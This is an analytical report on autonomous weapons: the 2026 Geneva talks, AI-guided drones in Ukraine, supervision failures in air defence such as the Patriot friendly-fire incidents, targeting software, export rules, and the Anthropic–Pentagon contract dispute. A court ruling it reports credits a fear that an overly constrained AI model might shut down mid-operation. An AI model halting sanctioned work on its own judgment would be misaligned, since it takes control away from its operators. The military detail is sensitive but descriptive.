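The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of both governments, reports that a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. By Friday night, delegates had replaced the protocol with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and the text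 no longer contained them by half past three.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed to reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". The work is to take two years, and Thoni expected it to establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate. The mandate does not rule out a binding protocol, but any one state can block one.

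Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the mine and cluster-munition treaties did so after talks there disappointed them. That freed them from the consensus rule and produced clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

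## Remotely piloted weapons that can finish an attack alone

While diplomats in Geneva argued over wording, engineers in Ukraine and Russia were adding functions to remotely piloted drones one module at a time. They usually started with the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed from its camera. The basic version is about as close to purely remote operation as any weapon gets. The pilot controls every tilt, turn and change of power by hand, and the drone usually crashes if it loses its radio link.

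When SIPRI surveyed autonomy in weapons in 2017, loitering munitions such as the Harpy were the only offensive weapons it knew of that could find and engage targets by themselves. A module that lets a cheap FPV drone finish its attack without the pilot now costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the study.

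### Why jamming drives the change

A jammer broadcasts a strong signal on the frequency a drone uses and drowns out the pilot's commands. According to Bondar's study, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control just before impact. Other jammers cover much larger areas, and Ukrainian ones sometimes cut off Ukraine's own drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

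If software can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, the drone no longer needs its pilot once it enters the jammed zone. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete a mission after jamming cut the link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) explains why this may be making jamming less effective.

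A drone can resist jamming without autonomy if it trails a fibre-optic cable, because it has no radio signal to jam and its pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable is heavy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which Bondar published in April 2026, finds that onboard guidance gives comparable protection without the loss of range and explosive payload. CSIS reported in July 2026 that one FPV strike can occupy three to six people, so an army short of soldiers also has a reason to hand some of that work to software.

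### From holding course to choosing a target

The simplest addition keeps a drone on course through jamming. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, shows the pilot how badly interference is affecting the signal. When jamming starts, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Nobody directs the drone during that stretch, so it arguably stops being a "remotely operated platform" in the Pentagon's 2023 terms, but the pilot still selects all the targets.

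Many consumer drones fly back to their launch point when they lose the control link. Software then ends the mission, which goes further than holding course, but this would still have complied with the Pentagon's old lost-link rule because the drone attacks nothing. Returning suits a reconnaissance aircraft better than a drone that would carry a live warhead back to its own crew. The drone also has to find its way back, and jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link.

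To navigate without satellites, a drone can compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already doing this in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out. Ukraine's long-range strike drones use a similar method to cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of jamming along the border, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. One of them, the Lyutyi, can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly handles the final approach by hand. With an FPV drone that has a lock-on module, a pilot flies most of the route and software takes over at the end. Either drone could be called "partly autonomous", and in both cases people have chosen the target.

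Locking on to a marked target counters jamming most directly. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes the $50 to $100 module, demonstrated this function to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and one algorithm then tracked it while another flew the drone. American policy treats this as terminal guidance and so classes the drone as semi-autonomous. If the link has failed, however, nobody can call off the attack, and "impossibility of termination" is one of China's five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon.

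Russia's cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone can track a moving object that stands out from its background without recognising what it is, according to CSIS. If the software mistakenly switched from the marked vehicle to one passing beside it, the drone would hit something nobody had selected, even though it was not designed to select targets.

Target recognition is a separate function. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap, with software that can identify infantry, trucks, artillery, tanks, civilian cars and several other types of target. The system can lock on from a kilometre away. As long as the pilot still picks the target, the recognition software only cues the pilot.

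After that, an engineer needs to add fairly little for the drone to choose among the candidates. The program can already find trucks and steer into one, so it lacks only an instruction to attack the best match without waiting. ZIR is working towards a drone that can search an assigned zone and attack what it finds there, all without communications. Such a weapon would cross the American and UN lines, as the Harpy does, but not the higher British and French ones.

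### What terminal guidance does to hit rates

Bondar's 2025 study reports that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Its evidence is that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS the figures were correct. The study gives no number of flights, no comparison group and no definition of success precise enough for someone else to repeat the count.

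The baseline is also uncertain. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed about 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) uses the higher range as the baseline and reports a rise to around 80 per cent. Bondar's figures imply that terminal guidance multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 8, although the study summarises the gain as three to four times. Kirichenko's figures imply a multiple of 1.6 to 2.7. Terminal guidance therefore probably helps a novice far more than an expert, which fits Bondar's finding that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

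Other reasons for caution are that some of the interviewees sell the modules, and that units may save guided drones for easier targets or better weather, which nobody seems to have corrected for. "Hit" is also used fairly loosely. Operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius, not on the weak point of a tank's armour, so the tank may survive. The study adds that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this is roughly consistent with the quoted percentages and may be the same estimate in another form.

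The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, because jamming and signal delay do the most harm in the last few hundred metres, where lock-on removes the need for a signal. The exact multiple is much less certain than both armies' demand for more of these drones.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military was aiming for AI guidance in at least half of its 2025 purchases, according to Breaking Defense. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic AI functions. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a loitering munition that costs far more.

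### Capability, setting and use

People who argue about whether a weapon is autonomous are often describing different things. Its capability is what the hardware and software could do. Its setting is the mode its crew puts it in. Its use is what happened in a particular attack, including whether a person picked the target. The best-known cases look like this:

| Weapon | Capability | Setting | Use |
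|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Finds and attacks radars of a set type | Chooses the radar itself | Crews need no particular radar in mind |
| Switchblade 600, early versions | Pursues a selected target after losing its link | Pilot flies until the final dive | Operator selects the target |
| Altius 600 and 700 | Recognises targets and can complete a mission | Operator supervises | Operator reportedly approves each engagement |
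| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Maker says an operator carries out precision strikes | Reportedly attacked without a data link |
| Operation Spiderweb drones | Rank targets and fly on after losing the signal | Operator selects on a screen | Operators selected the final targets |
| V2U, mid-2025 | Reportedly finds and selects targets | Manual or automatic | Uncertain |
| V2U, late 2025 | Reportedly the same | Automatic only | Probably selected some targets itself |

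The Harpy is easy to classify because all three columns agree. They differ for the Altius because Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", while crews reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. That is correct under the American definitions, but the UN Chair's test of capability would count the Altius as autonomous whether or not its crew lets it act alone.

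Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. Operators selected the targets on their screens, while onboard software could identify and rank targets and correct the flight path if the signal failed. The operation was semi-autonomous by the American definition. This was typical, as the Institute for the Study of War found in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

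The Kargu-2 is harder to classify. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts took this to mean that it had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator fully performs precision strikes. The missing connection does not prove that the Kargu-2 selected its targets, because a munition can lose its link and continue towards something a person has already marked, as the Switchblade can. STM's statement describes how the company intends customers to use the weapon, but a militia in Libya may have used it differently.

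### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a small fixed-wing drone that can carry a warhead of up to three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence believes the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Its computer, a commercial Nvidia Jetson Orin module, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for recognising objects in images.

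Early V2Us had two modes, one of which let operators fly them by hand through a video link that used a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication, CSIS found, so nobody could have steered or stopped them after launch.

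The most striking account of a V2U attack is from May 2025, in the earlier period. Seven drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones selected their targets and made decisions as a group. But if V2Us captured a month or two later still had modems, a person may have seen the vehicles on a screen and redirected the drones. V2Us from the later period had no modem, so no one could have piloted them remotely, but they might have been flying to stored coordinates, as a cruise missile does. Together, the missing modem and the recognition software support Bondar's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

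Two publications from July 2026 seem to disagree about whether any fielded drone can complete an attack alone. Just Security cites reports that the V2U can carry out the whole kill chain without an operator. The CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, which proposes widening the Pentagon's definition to cover software, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone.

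Most of the conflict comes from the definitions. Bondar and Mande have in mind a machine that receives a goal and works out the rest, including planning its route, finding and identifying the target, and choosing how to strike. A V2U that follows a route people have planned and then picks a truck would not meet that definition, but it would probably count as autonomous under the Pentagon's. But the CSIS paper is not quite consistent. It calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the next sentence and later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

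### A petrol station and a "Terminator mode"

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In April, Bondar had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U, so it is doubtful that these deaths were the first.

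The physical evidence is unusually good. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators found cameras and a Jetson Orin computer, but no antennas, in the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain pictures it used for navigation and examine the code, which they said showed what kinds of target it could recognise.

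It is less clear that the drone was autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. According to The Insider, operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software then looked for propane tanks. If the target was the station, people had selected it, and the software chose only where to hit it, as many homing missiles do. But if the target was a tank, the software selected it. The first reading is plausible because a petrol station is a single, bounded object, but it would be wrong if the software could also have attacked a propane tank down the road. In either case, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the station, so the three people died because of a navigation failure and probably not because the software had selected them.

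A reported Ukrainian test is much easier to classify, but the evidence for it is thinner. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said in 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters around the middle of 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". According to his account in Glavnoe.in.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front, then searched for targets and attacked them with no link and no video. Piloted drones later found that they had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". People had chosen only an area, so these drones would be autonomous under both the American and the UN definitions. But Kokhanovskyy was not present, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

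### What an outsider can check

Russia's exclusion of ordnance is the easiest test to apply, since anyone can see whether a drone is built to destroy itself, but it gives a strange result. Ukrainian experts have described a reconnaissance V2U in which engineers replaced the warhead with batteries and added a parachute for landing. This version could meet Russia's 2024 definition of an autonomous system, which covers support missions, but the armed version could not because it counts as ordnance.

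An inspector can also check fairly easily whether anyone could have stopped a weapon after launch by looking for an antenna and receiver, and radio monitoring helps. The answer matters for China's criterion and for whether the weapon can count as operator-supervised. However, this evidence does not show who selected the target, and finding an antenna does not prove that anyone was using it.

Video is weaker evidence of whether software or a person was flying. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, said the weapon had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, and its upgraded guidance suggested that software had flown the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a person's. They may well be right, but as the software improves, its flying will be harder to distinguish from a person's.

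Someone with access to a weapon's software can check whether it is capable of selecting and engaging targets by itself, which is the question in the UN text. Examining the hardware alone is not enough, because the same camera and computer can match terrain, follow a marked truck or choose one. Inspectors could load the program on a test drone, show it several vehicles, and see whether it attacks without approval. After a strike, they need luck to recover software they can read. The Zaporizhzhia computer was readable, but Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software so that an enemy cannot study it. Small Wars Journal notes that an update can significantly expand a weapon's abilities within a week of its purchase, so an inspection's findings apply only to the version inspected.

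The American test of intended use is the hardest for an outsider to verify. Two identical drones can fall into different categories because of a menu setting or an instruction in a unit's orders, and an army can change either before an inspector arrives.

It is nearly as hard to establish whether a person picked the specific target in a given attack, though a mission file would help. If the drone's memory held the position of one petrol station, a person had chosen that place, whereas a search area and a list of vehicle types would suggest that the machine picked the target. Drones that work without a link leave no operator's video and few logs, so the mission file may be the only record, and the explosion usually destroys it. Some of the AI-equipped drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, but investigators cannot count on that happening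 often.

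## Supervisors who can only veto, and software that picks targets

Once a drone with no antenna is launched, nobody can stop it. Air-defence crews do have a console, a display and the authority to call off a shot, but often only a few seconds to do so. American policy classifies their weapons as operator-supervised but still autonomous.

### How long the operator has

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. It first went to sea in 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists the functions Phalanx can perform by itself: search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and checking whether it has destroyed the target.

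In manual mode, the Phalanx gun's computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer also fires. The operator can then only break off the engagement, using a manual override described in *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a U.S. Navy article, describes a threat "seconds from impact" and automated responses faster than human reactions. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which catalogues 28 air-defence systems from open sources, gives more exact figures. The table combines some of those figures with one from a British inquiry into a 2003 accident.

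| System | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, Crotale, Kashtan-M, Rapier FSC, Pantsir-S1 | About 6 seconds | Detection to engagement in automatic mode |
| Tor-M1 | As little as 8 seconds | Identification to launch |
| S-400 | 9 to 10 seconds | Estimated response time |
| Patriot in automatic mode | A few seconds | Time in which an operator can veto |
| Patriot, March 2003 | About a minute | Time one crew had to decide |

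Goalkeeper is a ship's gun much like Phalanx. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers nearly two kilometres in six seconds. To veto an attack in that time, an operator would have to notice the target, identify it, conclude that the computer is wrong and reach the override.

In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx gun. Watts says in his evidence to the Lords that, once in automatic mode, the gun can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements can be true if switching on automatic mode counts as authorising release, but that authorisation then covers every target that appears until somebody switches the mode off.

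The Patriot, an American missile system with a much longer range, also has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley, who worked with such systems for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army's attitude changed in the 1991 Gulf War because crews did not have time to work through a ballistic missile engagement by hand.

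### Two allied aircraft

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The system also sent the Tornado an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It got no reply, and the battery's crew fired.

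Bode and Watts discuss this shootdown as a problem of supervising a weapon in automatic mode. In the British account, however, the crew launched the missile themselves, after having about a minute to decide against it. Their approval did not prevent the shootdown, because their only evidence was the machine's mistaken classification.

The inquiry found several reasons for this. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode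 that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working apart from its headquarters, much as in NATO's 1973 definition. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

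After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but leave the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. Hawley recounts that a battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

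The standby arrangement formally gave people more than a veto, since the weapon could no longer fire until somebody acted. But the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that his order would also release the weapon. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

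### Blame and arithmetic

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reached similar conclusions about trust. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted operators to have more control. It also blamed the IFF equipment, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and poor data sharing between air-defence systems.

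Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army, which became complacent after 1991 and reduced the training and experience of its crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem further back, to a disconnect between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. These explanations are compatible, because poor software makes good training more important.

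Patriot's record looks quite different depending on the measure used. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Measured against friendly flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the task force counted eight certain successes and one probable success. An operator deciding whether to believe the screen should care most about the 18 per cent, because it shows how often the target was wrong when Patriot fired.

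After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its specific permission before firing. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can request permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the change.

### When a veto counts as control

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air-defence weapons has become "meaningless" in some situations. They say meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort, which is all that a veto guarantees. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and could have held fire, but they knew too little about the airspace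 and the weaknesses in how Patriot classified targets.

Supervisors also have trouble staying alert. After the 2003 accidents, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. He writes that US law had for about 20 years required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that officials would say they had met the requirement when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console.

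Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

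This suggests that a short course on an AI system could make an operator's judgement worse, though the experiment did not test that directly. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not trained crews who believed a missile was coming at them. The result is better evidence for Hawley's case for deeper training than for any estimate of how often a soldier would override a Patriot.

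Accident studies are limited in a different way, because they cannot show how often supervision works. Bode and Watts, for example, examined in detail four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. A correct veto prevents such an accident and rarely leads to an inquiry.

People can also die when operators trust an automated system too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Bode and Watts write that the ship's Aegis system was correctly displaying the aircraft's movements but the crew disregarded it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none, and gives the example of ship defences that must react at superhuman speed. Hawley, despite his warnings, also accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation.

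A rule should therefore not treat every veto as control, or a weak veto as proof that nobody is in control. A Phalanx operator has very little control over a single burst, but the ship's captain can have much more by switching on automatic mode only when missiles are likely and switching it off near an airport. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, used similar reasoning when it judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they work in fairly controlled environments, target munitions and allow an override. Bode and Watts think this judgment is too generous. Their Patriot cases lend them some support, since Patriot's operators also had an override, but Patriot was defending airspace full of friendly aircraft, a much harder setting than open sea.

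### Software that never fires

The Tornado crew's display identified what the crew were looking at and left them to decide whether to fire. Armies now use software to do this on a much larger scale. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets but does not itself apply force. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require the machine to both select and engage the target, so they exclude such software no matter how much of the selecting it does.

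Sari defends the distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons, citing among other work a 2025 comparison by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI. The software informs a decision to use violence, while the weapon carries out the violence, so only the weapon is clearly subject to the law on weapons. Sari adds that an autonomous weapon can carry only limited sensors and computing power, so he expects it to rely on earlier target selection by people or other systems.

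That last point also makes the distinction uncomfortable. Suppose headquarters software scans 200 vehicles on a road and marks three as rocket launchers. An analyst reviews the three and approves one for attack. The analyst has selected the target, so the drone that hits it counts as semi-autonomous. But nobody looked at the 197 vehicles the software rejected, and if the analyst sees only a labeled, cropped image of each of the other three, he or she may have little basis for disagreeing with the software. The software has done more of the choosing than a Harpy that picks one of two radars in an empty desert, yet only the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon.

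The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the sources said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check each target against the law and military rules.

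Both accounts could describe the same software. A database that assigns people a score is a tool if an analyst then examines the evidence for an hour, but it comes close to making the decision if the analyst spends only 20 seconds. A record of how long the checks took and how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions would settle the matter.

American officers give a similar assurance. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the AI's work at each step. In trials, software that also recommended the order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than human planners. The Pentagon has since made the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, a permanent programme. According to Liang, the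 Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to record the data and logic used to select targets. An investigator could learn more from those records than from knowing only that someone had approved a target.

### Should command software count as a weapon?

CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to stop defining autonomy by the drone or missile alone. Their 2026 paper keeps the directive's test of selecting and engaging targets without an operator, but applies it to any "agent", which could be in a munition or could be the software that commands munitions.

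Bondar and Mande mean programs that combine intelligence from many sensors, track friendly drones and assign tasks. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and it now helps coordinate around 400 types of drone. People still decide on the strikes. Bondar and Mande expect that this kind of software will soon be able to choose a truck, choose a drone and send the drone to the truck. Every drone in such a force could be simple and only follow commands, so an inspector who examined the drones one at a time would find nothing autonomous.

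The current directive arguably covers this already. Software cannot be an operator, so when command software picks a truck as a target and sends a drone to attack it, the two together form a system that selects and engages targets by itself. The June 2026 UN draft likewise described a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". The proposal would make it certain that officials have to review the command software itself, not just each new drone connected to it. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military tasks would fall under the present definitions.

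One objection is that the proposal could cover ordinary command systems. Bondar and Mande's definition requires the agent to select and engage targets, which would exclude a program that only draws maps. But they also say the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that routes ammunition trucks or allocates radio frequencies can lead to a kill. If the Pentagon adopted the broader wording, its reviewers would have to examine a lot of harmless software, or write so many exemptions that the definition would do little to determine which software needs review. The narrower wording avoids most of this, but it also excludes Lavender, at least if the Israeli military's description of it is right.

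Another objection is that the law already binds the commander, because the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I applies whether a scout or an algorithm suggested the target. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody would be responsible, but it is less help to a commander who cannot tell how often the software is wrong. Senior review would at least make somebody test the software first, whereas the duty to verify applies to each attack and does not specify who must test the software or how.

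Bondar and Mande want the United States to build such software quickly, with systematic evaluation, and they call indefinite caution "not a neutral posture". They also want the military to own it, so that no chief executive can take it away.

### A definition in a contract

That last concern was already before the courts. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred it from military contracts.

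Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a vendor's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which it denied.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The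 majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an important operation. Anthropic said it was considering options including review by the full court.

Each side has a reasonable point about who should decide. A military cannot easily plan missions if a supplier may object to them, and elected governments, not companies, normally set the rules for using force. But a company knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and it can ordinarily refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. "Any lawful use" would not have ruled out autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them and the directive is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite.

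The quarrel also left a contract to do the work of a definition. "Fully autonomous weapon" is not one of the directive's categories. Consider three things the military might do with a language model:

- It could put the model in a munition that finds and attacks targets alone. Almost any reading of the phrase covers this.
- It could have the model rank targets for an analyst who approves each one. Most readings leave this out, even if the analyst takes 20 seconds.
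- It could let the model assign targets to a swarm of drones while an officer watches and can cancel. The directive would probably call this system autonomous but operator-supervised. Whether it is "fully" autonomous depends on how much a veto counts.

Militaries are much more likely to run a large language model at a headquarters than inside a small drone, so the second and third uses are the most likely to cause a dispute. When a definition in the directive is vague, officials can settle its meaning one weapon at a time. A supplier and a customer have no such procedure unless they write one into the contract. Neither court had to decide what the phrase meant, because the cases concerned the Pentagon's response to the refusal.

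The parties could have avoided some of the difficulty by naming a function instead of a type of weapon. For example, a clause could have barred the model from sending an engagement order until a person had approved that particular target. The Pentagon might well have rejected this too, especially for missile defence, but both sides would have known what they were disagreeing about.

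## How export controls treat unmanned machines

Anthropic tried to limit what a customer did with its models through a contract. Governments try to limit what foreign buyers can do by requiring a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. A licensing official usually has to decide before the buyer has used the product. Export rules for drones therefore depend mostly on how far a machine can fly, how long it can stay up and how much it can carry, and very few depend on who or what steers it.

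### How a control list works

A control list consists of numbered entries, each with a technical description. If a company's product matches an entry, the company must apply for a licence, and officials then consider the buyer, the destination and the likely use. If the product matches no entry, the company can usually ship it freely, although many countries also have "catch-all" rules for goods that the seller knows will go into certain weapons.

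Most entries on export control lists come from groups of governments that agree on common lists. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, draws on five international agreements. The two that matter most for unmanned machines are the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The MTCR, which dates from 1987, is meant to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. In the UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), an M or a W beneath an entry shows which of the two it came from.

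Neither group can enforce its list. The missile regime is an informal, voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The partners apply its guidelines, which cover both armed and unarmed drones, through their own laws and tell one another about licences they have refused.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

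The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts drones into two main categories. A drone belongs to Category I if it can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Partners are supposed to start from a strong presumption against exporting it. A drone that can fly 300 kilometres but can't deliver a 500-kilogram payload that far belongs to Category II, where officials have more discretion. The EU was still using this version of the annex when it updated its own list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

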